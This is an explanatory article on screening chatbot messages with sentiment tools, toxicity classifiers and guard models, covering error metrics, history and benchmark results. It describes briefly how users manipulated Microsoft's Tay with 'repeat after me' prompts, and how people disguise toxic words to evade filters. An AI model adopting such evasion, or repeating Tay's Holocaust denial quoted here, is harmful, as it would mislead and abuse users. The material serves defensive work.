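# Screening messages to conversational AI with sentiment and toxicity classifiers

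## What does it mean to screen a message before a chatbot answers it?

Input screening means checking a user's message to a chatbot or voice assistant before the main model, a large language model, replies. The screening tool is usually a classifier, a separate and much smaller model that only sorts messages into categories such as safe and unsafe. Companies run these classifiers to keep their chatbots from helping with crimes and to identify users who may be about to hurt themselves.

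Many of the filters are based on two older technologies, sentiment analysis and toxicity classification. Sentiment analysis automatically estimates whether a text or utterance expresses positive, negative or neutral feeling. It usually produces a polarity score, which runs from positive to negative, and product reviews were among its first uses. Toxicity classifiers were first used to moderate online comments. Developers train them on comments labelled by human annotators, and the classifiers then score new comments for toxicity, meaning rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language. Researchers developed both tools mainly for text that people write to or for other people, which differs from messages to a chatbot.

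### One message, step by step

Suppose a user asks a phone company's chatbot, "How do I get onto my neighbour's wifi without the password?" The company's software first sends the message to a classifier, which returns a score for its confidence that the message is of a kind the company wants to catch. OpenAI, for instance, offers developers a free moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, illicit acts and intent to self-harm. The wifi question might score 0.6 for illicit acts, which OpenAI illustrates with the phrase "how to shoplift".

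To turn a score into a decision, the company sets a threshold and flags any message that scores above it. It would flag the wifi question at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. OpenAI's service also returns a yes-or-no flag, but OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic grounds for blocking. OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to reset their thresholds later.

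If the system does not flag the message, it goes to the main model, which writes a reply or itself declines to answer. If the system flags the message, the simplest option is to block it, so the main model never receives it and the user sees a standard notice. The other common option is to reroute the message to a different model, which answers instead.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reroutes some flagged requests and blocks others. According to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When they flag a request to write a working software exploit, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. When they flag an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, Anthropic blocks the request. The classifiers also check everything else the model takes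 in with the message, such as files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

Rerouting does not have to mean using a weaker model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, in a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. OpenAI's rerouting is meant to get a vulnerable user a better answer, whereas Anthropic's limits what someone can get from a dangerous request.

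The main model could screen messages itself, but it often does not, partly because of cost. An early edition of Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers, had a small model answer Y or N to whether the user's request referred to "harmful, pornographic, or illegal activities". Code then blocked the message or let it through, and the developer paid for the large model only when the answer was N. For a platform with a billion short posts a month, the current edition gives a cost of about $3,610 with the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and $180,500 with Claude Opus 5. It also offers a scale with four levels of risk. A developer might block high-risk messages automatically and refer users who send many medium-risk ones to a human reviewer.

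Some systems also screen the chatbot's reply, which is called output screening, and others screen only the reply. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* that a developer has to choose both where to intervene and what happens after something is flagged. A voice assistant that relies on OpenAI's moderation service has to transcribe the recording first, because the service does not classify audio. However, OpenAI states in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* that the classifiers it runs on its own products assess audio too.

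### Four things a filter might look for

The wifi question was a request for help with something forbidden. A filter can also screen for quite different things, and calling them all "harmful" can hide the differences.

Sentiment analysis measures negative feeling. "This is the worst phone I have ever owned and I regret buying it" has strongly negative polarity, but it insults nobody, asks for nothing forbidden and gives no reason to fear for the writer.

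Whether a message is toxic depends on how its writer talks to or about people. For example, "Great news, the idiots next door are finally moving out!" insults the neighbors even though the writer is delighted.

A harmful request is a request for help with something dangerous or forbidden, even if it is worded politely. For example, the message "Good morning! Could you please help me write a text that gets my grandmother to send me her bank PIN? Thank you so much!" contains no rude words, and a sentiment tool would probably score it as positive.

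A user may also be in danger without complaining, insulting anyone or asking for anything: "I've found a new home for the cat and written all the letters. I feel calm today." This case is the hardest of the four to detect from one message, because someone about to move abroad could write the same thing.

Anthropic's current guide contains similar contrasts. Its sample comments to allow include "I hate Mondays" and praise for an actor who "killed it", while those to remove include a cheerful announcement that the reader has won a gift card. OpenAI's thirteen categories cover toxic wording (harassment and hate), harmful requests (illicit acts) and users in danger (self-harm intent), but none of them measures negative feeling as such.

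### Counting the errors

Every filter makes two kinds of mistake, and the standard measures count them. Suppose 100 messages reach a chatbot, human readers judge 10 of them harmful, and the filter flags 17.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Some testers instead report specificity, the share of harmless messages that pass, here 90%. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. This filter flags only one in ten harmless messages, but more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless messages are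 much more common than harmful ones.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly, is of little use here. The filter in the table is 89% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

Benchmarks therefore tend to report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figures in the table give an F1 of 59%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter needs both to be high to have a good F1. A filter with 100% precision and 1% recall would have an F1 of about 2%.

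If the company raises its threshold so that the filter flags only 5 of the harmful messages and 1 of the harmless ones, precision rises to 83% and the false-positive rate falls to about 1%, but recall drops to 50%. F1 rises slightly, to 63%, even though half of the harmful messages now get through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, recommends favouring recall in clinical tools and child safety, and specificity in consumer chat.

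Companies make this choice openly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would turn away many people with legitimate questions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related reroutings by about 85%. Unlike moving the threshold, retraining can reduce false positives without lowering recall if the classifier gets better at separating dangerous messages from legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that the new version still "generally" triggers on dangerous biology, but gives no figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes a move towards stricter blocking. It reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, but cause some friction for harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model.

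A classifier can also detect some categories better than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results from September 2024 as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.832 for harassment, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.747 for illicit acts. The differences are only a rough guide, because this measure also depends on how common each category is in the test data.

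### A short history

The earliest filters compared each message with a list of forbidden strings of letters and rejected or overwrote any match. In April 1996 the profanity filter of the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a forbidden four-letter string. In 2004 Craig Cockburn reported that the email service Hotmail would not accept his surname. Hotmail at first told him to spell it C0ckburn, with a zero, but the same substitution would also get an obscenity past the filter.

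The problem reached chatbots with Tay, an experimental bot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from its exchanges with users, and some users promptly fed it racist and sexist phrases, often by telling it to repeat after them. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published an apology that Friday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

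Tay had a filter of sorts, which gave canned answers on a few contentious subjects. A toxicity filter on incoming messages would probably have stopped much of the repeat-after-me abuse. It would not have stopped all of Tay's offensive tweets, because Tay could also respond offensively to harmless questions. For example, when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

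From 2017, developers could use a score from a trained model instead of a word list. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. It did badly on chatbot traffic when Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it for *ToxicChat*, using messages people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot with a public demonstration site. About 7% of the messages in their collection were toxic. At the threshold of 0.7 recommended on Perspective's website, 90.9% of the messages it flagged were toxic (its precision), but it caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages (its recall), for an F1 of 5.3%.

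The problem was largely the training examples. Lin and colleagues found that the same language model had a recall of 19.0% on the Vicuna messages when trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, and 68.7% when trained on other messages to Vicuna.

Developers have since trained guard models to judge users' messages to an AI system, its replies, or both against a safety policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a recent one, which rates the user's message and the reply separately as safe or unsafe. Developers can substitute their own policy or turn on a reasoning step before the rating.

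### Why a chatbot is not a comment section

People write differently to a machine. Lin and colleagues observe that social media users typically post their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and that the toxic part may hide inside a friendly-sounding question. The audience is different too. A comment does its harm when other people read it, so a moderator who removes the comment removes the harm. A message to a chatbot ordinarily has no human reader. An insult that someone types at the machine reaches nobody else, and the things to worry about are the reply that a message might obtain and the trouble its writer may already be in. (Tay was an exception, because it published its replies.)

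The wording of a message to a chatbot is therefore a poorer guide to its purpose than the wording of a comment under a news article. A user who writes "You are worthless" after a chatbot gets a train time wrong is being abusive, but the abuse has no victim. A user who writes "My husband told me 'you are worthless' again last night, what should I do?" is quoting someone else. A teacher might ask whether "you are worthless" counts as bullying, and a user who writes "'You are worthless' is all I hear in my head, please talk to me" is pleading for help.

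A classifier trained mostly on insulting comments may well give all four a high score. Artificial Analysis tried to address part of this problem in its policy for testing guard models. The policy distinguishes requests for harmful content from depictions of it, and both from benign mentions, such as a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history. Under these definitions, the teacher's question is a benign mention, and the husband's words might count as a depiction of harassment. The plea for help neither requests nor encourages anything forbidden, so "safe" is the most natural label for it under the policy.

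## Does negative sentiment show that a message is harmful?

Toxic comments are more negative than ordinary ones on average, so a sentiment score is weak evidence of toxicity. However, it is often misleading for the messages that a chatbot company most wants to catch. Fraudsters have good reason to sound cheerful, and people who are grieving or frightened sound negative without meaning anyone harm.

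### How a word list scores a message

The simplest sentiment tools look up each word of a message in a sentiment lexicon, a list that gives words positive or negative values. *A new ANEW* (Nielsen, 2011) describes one such list, AFINN, whose 2,477 entries have values from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). Nielsen started it in 2009 to analyse tweets about a UN climate conference and chose all the values alone. Most words have a value of +2 or −2, and strong obscenities usually have −4 or −5. Nielsen left out ambiguous words such as "mean" and "patient".

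Suppose two people write to a chatbot. The first writes, "My daughter moved out today. I feel helpless and alone, and so tired." The second writes, "Please help me tell my aunt about a splendid investment opportunity I have invented, so that she will trust me with her savings." The tool adds up the values of the listed words in each message and compares the sum with a threshold. In this example, the company flags any message with a sum of −3 or lower. The values come from a copy of AFINN in an Apache Software Foundation code repository.

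| Message | Words on the list | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad parent | helpless (−2), alone (−2), tired (−2) | −6 | Flagged |
| Fraudster | please (+1), help (+2), splendid (+3), opportunity (+2), trust (+1) | +9 | Passed |

Moving the threshold would not help. The fraudster's message scores higher than the parent's, so any threshold that flags the fraudster's message also flags the parent's.

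Some tools divide the sum by the number of words, so that length alone does not make a message's score extreme. The parent's 13 words then average −0.46 and the fraudster's 23 words average +0.39, so the order of the two messages stays the same. VADER, another tool based on a word list, adjusts the sum by a set of rules and converts the result to a scale from −1 to +1. According to vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, researchers typically treat scores between −0.5 and +0.5 as neutral.

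A plain sum of word values ignores the word "not", so Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2018), in *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments*, reversed the values of the five words after a negation. With AFINN's values, "I am not happy" then scores −3 instead of +3. But this rule can also reverse words that the negation doesn't apply to. In "The film was not funny but interesting", it reverses both "funny" (+4) and "interesting" (+2), giving −6. Only "funny" should be reversed, which would give −2.

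Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury also tried a method that analyses the grammar of the sentence. It found exactly the right words to reverse in 43% of test sentences, compared with 9% for the five-word rule. But it took almost thirty times as long, and they chose the five-word rule because online communities can receive thousands of messages a second.

Word lists measure feeling only moderately well. Nielsen compared AFINN's scores with human ratings of 1,000 tweets, each rated by ten people. The correlation was 0.564, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. SentiStrength, which also handles negation, emoticons and unusual spellings, reached 0.610.

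Sentiment word lists also differ from one another. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury examined six lists, each with thousands of words, and found only 394 words common to all six. "Joke" is strongly positive in one list and negative in another. Such errors tend to cancel out in a long product review, but in a ten-word chat message a single wrong value can decide the score.

Word lists also give negative scores to unpleasant subjects, not just unpleasant feelings. De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018), in *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, found that hate speech usually scores as negative, which they consider a good clue. Their tools did less well on South African political debate, partly because many lists give "apartheid" a negative value. As a result, a neutral sentence about how a town was formed after apartheid ended was scored as negative. The filter in the example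 above would likewise flag a chatbot user's question "How can I prevent suicide?", because AFINN gives "prevent" −1 and "suicide" −2, for a total of −3.

### Models that learn from examples

A trained sentiment model learns from many texts with known sentiment, such as reviews with star ratings. It learns which patterns of words go with which rating, so it does not need a fixed value for each word. It can learn that "pretty useless" is worse than "useless", whereas AFINN gives "pretty" +1, which raises the score.

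Emotion models sort messages into categories such as anger, fear, sadness and joy. They can separate a grieving user from a furious one, which polarity cannot do because both are negative. The emotion category still does not show whether a user intends harm, because a customer may be furious about a bill and someone planning a fraud may feel nothing in particular.

Trained models therefore measure feeling more accurately, but a gap between feeling and toxicity remains. *AraDetox* (2026) gives a rough idea of its size. The study used GPT and Gemini models to rewrite toxic Arabic posts without the abuse while keeping their meaning, then ran three trained sentiment models on both versions. The sentiment models classified 72% to 75% of the original posts as negative, compared with 49% to 60% of the rewrites in standard Arabic.

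About a quarter of the toxic posts did not register as negative, and most of the negativity remained after the abuse was removed. Some of the remaining negativity may be toxicity that the rewriting missed, but much of it is probably ordinary criticism or unhappiness, which people can express without insulting anyone.

### The case for using sentiment

The strongest reason to add sentiment to a toxicity classifier is that people disguise toxic words. A user who writes "kl urself" may get past a word filter, but Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury expected the negative tone of the rest of the message to be harder to hide.

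They first checked whether polarity and toxicity were correlated in three collections of comments, one from Reddit and two from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The second Wikipedia collection came from a competition on Kaggle, a data science site. Depending on how they calculated the sentiment score, the correlation was between −0.20 and −0.25 on Reddit, between −0.35 and −0.40 on the first Wikipedia collection, and between −0.29 and −0.33 on the Kaggle comments. The minus sign means that more negative comments tended to be more toxic.

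These relationships are loose. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, so even at −0.40, polarity accounts for only about 16% of the variation in toxicity. Oddly, handling negation weakened the correlation in all three collections. The Reddit figure may be lowest because its toxicity labels came from an automatic tool rather than human annotators.

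Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury then trained a neural network to recognise toxic comments, once with sentiment values for individual words and once without. To imitate users who try to evade a filter, they replaced toxic words in the test comments with harmless ones that look similar, such as "kilt" for "kill". The network had not seen these replacements in training. Half of the comments in each collection were toxic, and the figures below are averages over three runs.

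| Test comments | Accuracy without sentiment | Accuracy with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Kaggle, disguised | 77.2% | 80.1% |
| Wikipedia | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia, disguised | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| Reddit | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Reddit, disguised | 83.0% | 83.9% |

Sentiment helped in every row, but the gain on undisguised comments was at most half a percentage point. The smallest gains could be due to chance. The largest gain, 2.9 points, was on the disguised Kaggle comments. That is a real benefit, but the disguises had lowered the classifier's score by 16 points, and adding sentiment made up less than a fifth of that.

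Sentiment might also give early warning that a conversation will turn toxic. In *Using Sentiment Information for Preemptive Detection of Toxic Comments in Online Conversations*, Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2020) tried to predict this from the first two messages of Wikipedia discussions. They used 1,270 pairs of discussions. Both discussions in each pair began civilly, but one later turned toxic. The model had to pick that one, so random guessing would be right half the time.

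An existing model that looked at features such as politeness and the use of "you" correctly predicted whether a discussion would turn toxic 58.6% of the time, and adding sentiment raised this to 60.5%. Sentiment helped in one discussion whose first message opened with an apology, which led the original model to predict that the discussion would stay civil. The model with sentiment also took account of "failed", "unbelievable", "useless" and "worst", and correctly predicted that the discussion would turn toxic. The participants ended up telling each other to shut up. But the opening messages complained about a slow procedure, and many people make such complaints without insulting anyone.

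The model's accuracy depended on the form of the sentiment information. Given only whether each of the first two messages was positive or negative overall, the model was right 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Given only the scores of the strongest positive and negative words in each message, it was right 55.7% of the time. A few strongly negative words suggested that a discussion would turn uncivil, while discussions that stayed civil tended to contain many mildly positive words.

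A chatbot filter that uses a single polarity score for each message has only the overall verdict, which was almost useless in this test. The neural network in the 2018 study also received values for individual words, so neither experiment supports blocking messages because their overall polarity is low.

Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury repeated the 2020 experiment on 26,964 stretches of chat from a video game. A player had reported the last message of each stretch, and the models had to predict from the ten messages before it whether a moderator would take action. Adding sentiment raised the accuracy of the better of their two models from 60.6% to 61.7%. Always predicting action would have been right 54% of the time. Using only the last three messages worked about as well as using ten, which suggests that the warning signs appear shortly before the trouble.

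More recently, *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) found a bigger effect when using a large language model to forecast whether discussions on the software site GitHub will turn hostile. The model first summarises each discussion in steps, one of which is to track how the sentiment changes. Removing that step lowered F1 by 7.8%, mostly because recall fell. Sentiment here means the model's description of how the mood develops over a discussion, which is much more detailed than a sum of word values.

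The Wikipedia and GitHub results concern people who provoke each other. A conversation with a chatbot has only one human, and the chatbot will not normally return an insult. A user's mood may still be worth following over several messages, but these experiments do not show that it would predict a harmful request.

### Offensive and hateful messages are about equally negative

The clearest evidence against using sentiment to detect harm comes from the harder task of distinguishing hate speech from merely offensive language. Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion. A tweet full of swear words about a football result is offensive but not hateful, so a moderator may want to leave it up while removing hate speech.

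In *HierSentNet*, Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024) tested whether sentiment helps with this distinction. They used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or neither. They trained simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences in the tweets, with and without VADER's sentiment scores. Because they kept everything else the same, the comparison is more informative than one between two complete systems, which may differ in other ways.

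VADER's scores for the three groups explain the result:

| Annotators' label | Average VADER score | Share scored as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | −0.35 | 66.8% |
| Offensive | −0.29 | 65.1% |
| Neither | +0.09 | 24.9% |

Hateful and offensive tweets are almost equally negative, so a polarity score does little to help a classifier tell them apart. Adding sentiment did not significantly change F1 for hate speech, but giving more weight in training to the rare hateful tweets raised it by about nine points in comparable models.

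Alve and colleagues also tried a word list that covers eight emotions, including anger and disgust, and again found no significant improvement. Anger words made up 6.7% of the words in offensive tweets but only 3.5% in hateful ones. The list detects swearing and insults, but hate speech may contain neither.

Sentiment did help on another collection, OLID, where the main question is whether a tweet is offensive. Alve and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. Sentiment raised macro-F1 from 72.8% to 75.3% when the classifier only had to separate offensive tweets from the rest. The gain was 2.8 points when it also had to identify whether an offensive tweet had a target, and of what kind.

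These results fit well with those of Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury. Sentiment can help separate abusive comments from ordinary ones, which are less negative on average, but it cannot do much to separate two kinds of abuse that are equally negative. It helps most when the classifier misses something in the text, either because the model is simple, as on OLID, or because a user has disguised the toxic words.

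Alve and colleagues tested linear models and a small neural network, but no transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots and guard models. They say transformers might use sentiment differently. *An Adaptive Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Implicit Sexism Detection* (2025) suggests that the benefit of sentiment can be small in a newer system too. Its detector, which also uses emotion and toxicity scores, had an F1 of 79.1% with sentiment and 78.2% without.

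### What would happen if polarity were the only filter?

The gains described so far came from adding sentiment to a model that also used other information about the text. A filter that used only polarity would do much worse, and Alve and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of its performance. They count a tweet as negative if VADER scores it below −0.05. By that standard, about 65% of the hateful and offensive tweets are negative, as are 25% of the others.

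Suppose the same percentages held for 1,000 messages to a chatbot. If 7% of them were toxic, as in the messages to Vicuna that Lin and colleagues collected, the filter would flag about 46 of the 70 toxic messages and about 232 of the 930 others. Its recall would be 65%, but its precision would be below 17%, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

The true figures would differ, since people write to chatbots in a different style and many of their questions express no feeling. A stricter threshold, such as −0.5, would flag fewer harmless messages but also miss more toxic ones. This estimate also covers only toxic language, the kind of harm that sentiment detects best.

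### Why friendly requests get through

The four example messages from the previous section show how polarity does on other kinds of harm. AFINN gives them these sums:

| Message | Words on the list | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a phone | worst (−3), regret (−2) | −5 |
| Delight that "the idiots next door" are leaving | great (+3) | +3 |
| Polite request for help in getting a grandmother's PIN | good (+3), please (+1), help (+2), thank (+2) | +8 |
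| User who has rehomed the cat and written letters | calm (+2) | +2 |

With the threshold at −3, the filter flags only the complaint, the one message of the four that gives no cause for concern.

The insult gets through partly because AFINN lists "idiot" but not "idiots". If the list included the plural with the same value, −3, the sum would be 0 and the message would still pass. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury found that missing insults caused most of their tool's errors. None of their six lists included "nut job" or "fruitcake". Some insults scored as positive because people use "gay" as an insult online, while the lists treat it as a positive word. A longer list would fix some of these mistakes.

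It would not fix the request for the PIN. Words such as "please", "help" and "thank" are normal in requests, and AFINN gives all of them positive values, so the more politely someone asks for help with a crime, the safer the message looks. Making those words neutral would only bring the score closer to zero. The question about getting onto a neighbour's wifi already scores exactly 0, because none of its words are on the list. It is a problem because of what the user wants to do, which the user can describe without expressing any feeling.

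People committing fraud or sexual grooming have a further reason to sound positive, since they are trying to win someone's trust. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury pointed this out in their 2018 study and expected that treating such cases separately from bullying and hate speech would give clearer results, but they did not test this. Flagging positive messages instead would not work, because most friendly messages are sincere.

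The message about the cat is harder still. "Calm" is a positive word and usually a good sign. Even a better sentiment model would probably score the message as calm or mildly positive, and it would be right about the feeling expressed. The message is worrying because it combines a new home for a pet, a set of letters and a sudden calm, and no measure of polarity detects that combination.

A sentiment score is better suited to cases where a company wants to measure unhappiness itself. The phone company might well want to know that a customer has a score of −5, so that it can pass the conversation to a human agent. If the score is wrong, the agent loses a few minutes.

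## How do toxicity classifiers and guard models reach a verdict?

Toxicity classifiers and guard models, unlike sentiment tools, predict how people would judge a message. Some take only the message as input. Others also take the chatbot's reply, and a few take the operator's written rules.

### From labelled comments to a score

To build a toxicity classifier, a developer first asks annotators to label comments. Suppose ten annotators see "You are worthless". Eight mark it as toxic and as an insult, and none marks it as a threat. The developer turns these answers into final labels, for example by following the majority, which would make the comment toxic and an insult but not a threat.

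An encoder, a language model that processes a whole text at once but does not write new text, then represents the comment's content as numbers. It splits the comment into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Each layer of the encoder adjusts every token's vector based on the other tokens in the comment. As a result, "killed" gets a different vector in "she killed it on stage" than in "he killed the dog", whereas a word list gives it the same value in both. Finally, the encoder combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole comment.

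The last layer of the classifier turns this vector into a probability for each category. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The total, z, can be any number, so a standard formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a z of 0 gives 0.5 and a z of −3 gives 0.05. Each category has its own weights, so "You are worthless" can score 0.88 as an insult and 0.05 as a threat.

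Training sets the weights. For each labelled comment, the training software calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. The software changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for all the comments, often several times.

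Annotators see a written definition of toxicity, but the classifier learns only from the labels they assign. If those labels don't match the definition, the classifier's scores won't either.

For its Perspective classifier, Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators could label a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic.

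Perspective's scores are also hard to interpret. They run from 0 to 1 like probabilities, but Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, and toxic messages are much rarer in most real traffic. Suppose that 70% of the comments with a score of 0.7 in that collection were toxic, odds of 7 to 3. If only 7% of messages are toxic, as in the Vicuna collection, the odds are multiplied by 7/93, and the chance that a message with this score is toxic falls to about 15%.

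Real messages may not fit this calculation either. For example, most of Perspective's flags on the Vicuna messages were right. A company therefore has to test a threshold on its own traffic, because it can't work out the error rate from the score.

Research cited by Hartmann and colleagues shows that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation does not mention. If a user pasted a long email into a chatbot and the last paragraph contained a threat, the score would not reflect it.

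### What researchers lose when Perspective closes

Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and answered in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

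Companies that use Perspective can switch to another filter, but researchers have a harder problem because many of them used its scores as measurements. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers, to measure online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29. In another 83, they tested Perspective itself as a baseline, and the remaining 18 were critiques.

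These measurements were less stable than they looked because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving researchers a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues describe how another team used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether a language model will continue them in a toxic way. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic openings by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A new language model could therefore have looked less toxic than an old one only because researchers scored it later.

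Jigsaw had a good reason to retrain, since people keep inventing slurs and coded insults. The problem was the lack of version numbers and a record of changes. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements.

Hartmann and colleagues also object that some developers used Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly rated a harmless dialect as toxic, the filter would remove that dialect from the training data, and the model would then score better on the test for avoiding it.

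To preserve some of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers can compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but they can't use the archive to score new ones.

The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. OpenAI's moderation service also uses a model that may change. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages. One advantage of Detoxify is that users can keep a copy. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their tools.

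### Guard models: learning from conversations with AI

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, set the pattern for most guard models. It judges a user's message or a chatbot's reply against a list of risk categories. According to *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), Meta built it by training Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), on about 13,000 further examples.

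Judging the message and the reply separately gives the operator more information. If a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's wifi and the chatbot suggests asking the neighbour, the request may break the rules while the reply does not. Many guard models also report whether the chatbot refused.

Llama Guard is a decoder, a language model that writes text one token at a time, including its verdict. A developer can compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the verdict tokens. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) gave guard models an unfinished answer that stopped just before the verdict, then compared the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. If "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.72 and "Safe" has 0.24, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24), or 0.75. The developer can then apply a threshold to this score.

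Decoders can be slow because they write one token at a time. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) returns to an encoder, with only 0.3 billion parameters. Its input begins with a list of tasks and their possible labels, such as "prompt safety" with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", followed by the text to check. Each label has a marker in front of it, and the encoder produces a vector for each marker that depends on both the label and the text. A small network turns each vector into a score.

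GLiGuard can therefore judge whether a message is safe, sort it into 14 harm categories, and look for 11 jailbreak strategies, which are tricks for getting a chatbot to ignore its rules, all in one pass. The probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1 because a message can't be both. The harm categories have independent probabilities because a message can fall into more than one, such as threats and hate speech.

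The operator then needs a rule for combining these answers. By default, GLiGuard's verdict is "unsafe" if the safety label is "unsafe" or the model assigns any harm category. Compared with using the safety label alone, this rule raised F1 from 95.8% to 99.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. But it lowered F1 from 73.0% to 69.0% on OpenAI's moderation test set, because it flagged more harmless messages. When the jailbreak label could also trigger a flag, F1 on that set fell to 66.9%, and Zaratiana and colleagues left that rule out of their default.

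GLiGuard averaged 87.7% F1 on users' messages, compared with 89.4% for the best guard model in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters. It was much faster than the larger models, taking 26 milliseconds to process a 64-token text. On the same graphics processor, Qwen3Guard-8B, an 8-billion-parameter decoder from Alibaba's Qwen team, took 426 milliseconds. ShieldGemma-27B, a much larger decoder from Google, took only 85 milliseconds because it outputs a single yes or no. The amount of text a filter generates can therefore affect its speed more than its size does.

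GLiGuard still has trouble with harmless messages that contain alarming words, and with harmful requests presented as role play. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose training data target the trouble with harmless messages. Astroware AI released it in July 2026 in two sizes, 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Both are decoders that take only the user's message and return a verdict and a policy category. They do not yet judge replies.

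The developers started from a written policy with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories, an approach they adapted from Anthropic. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmful messages and harmless ones with the same topic and similar vocabulary. For example, they might pair "How do I get my grandmother's bank PIN without her noticing?" with "How do I stop someone getting my grandmother's bank PIN without her noticing?" Alarming words appear in both, so the model can't rely on vocabulary alone and has to learn the difference in purpose.

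On seven benchmarks, the smaller version averaged 90.9% F1, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, and missed 9.5% of the harmful messages. The larger one had an F1 of 92.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The developers reviewed the remaining misses and concluded that most came from wrong labels in the benchmarks. They may be right, but they were judging their own model's errors.

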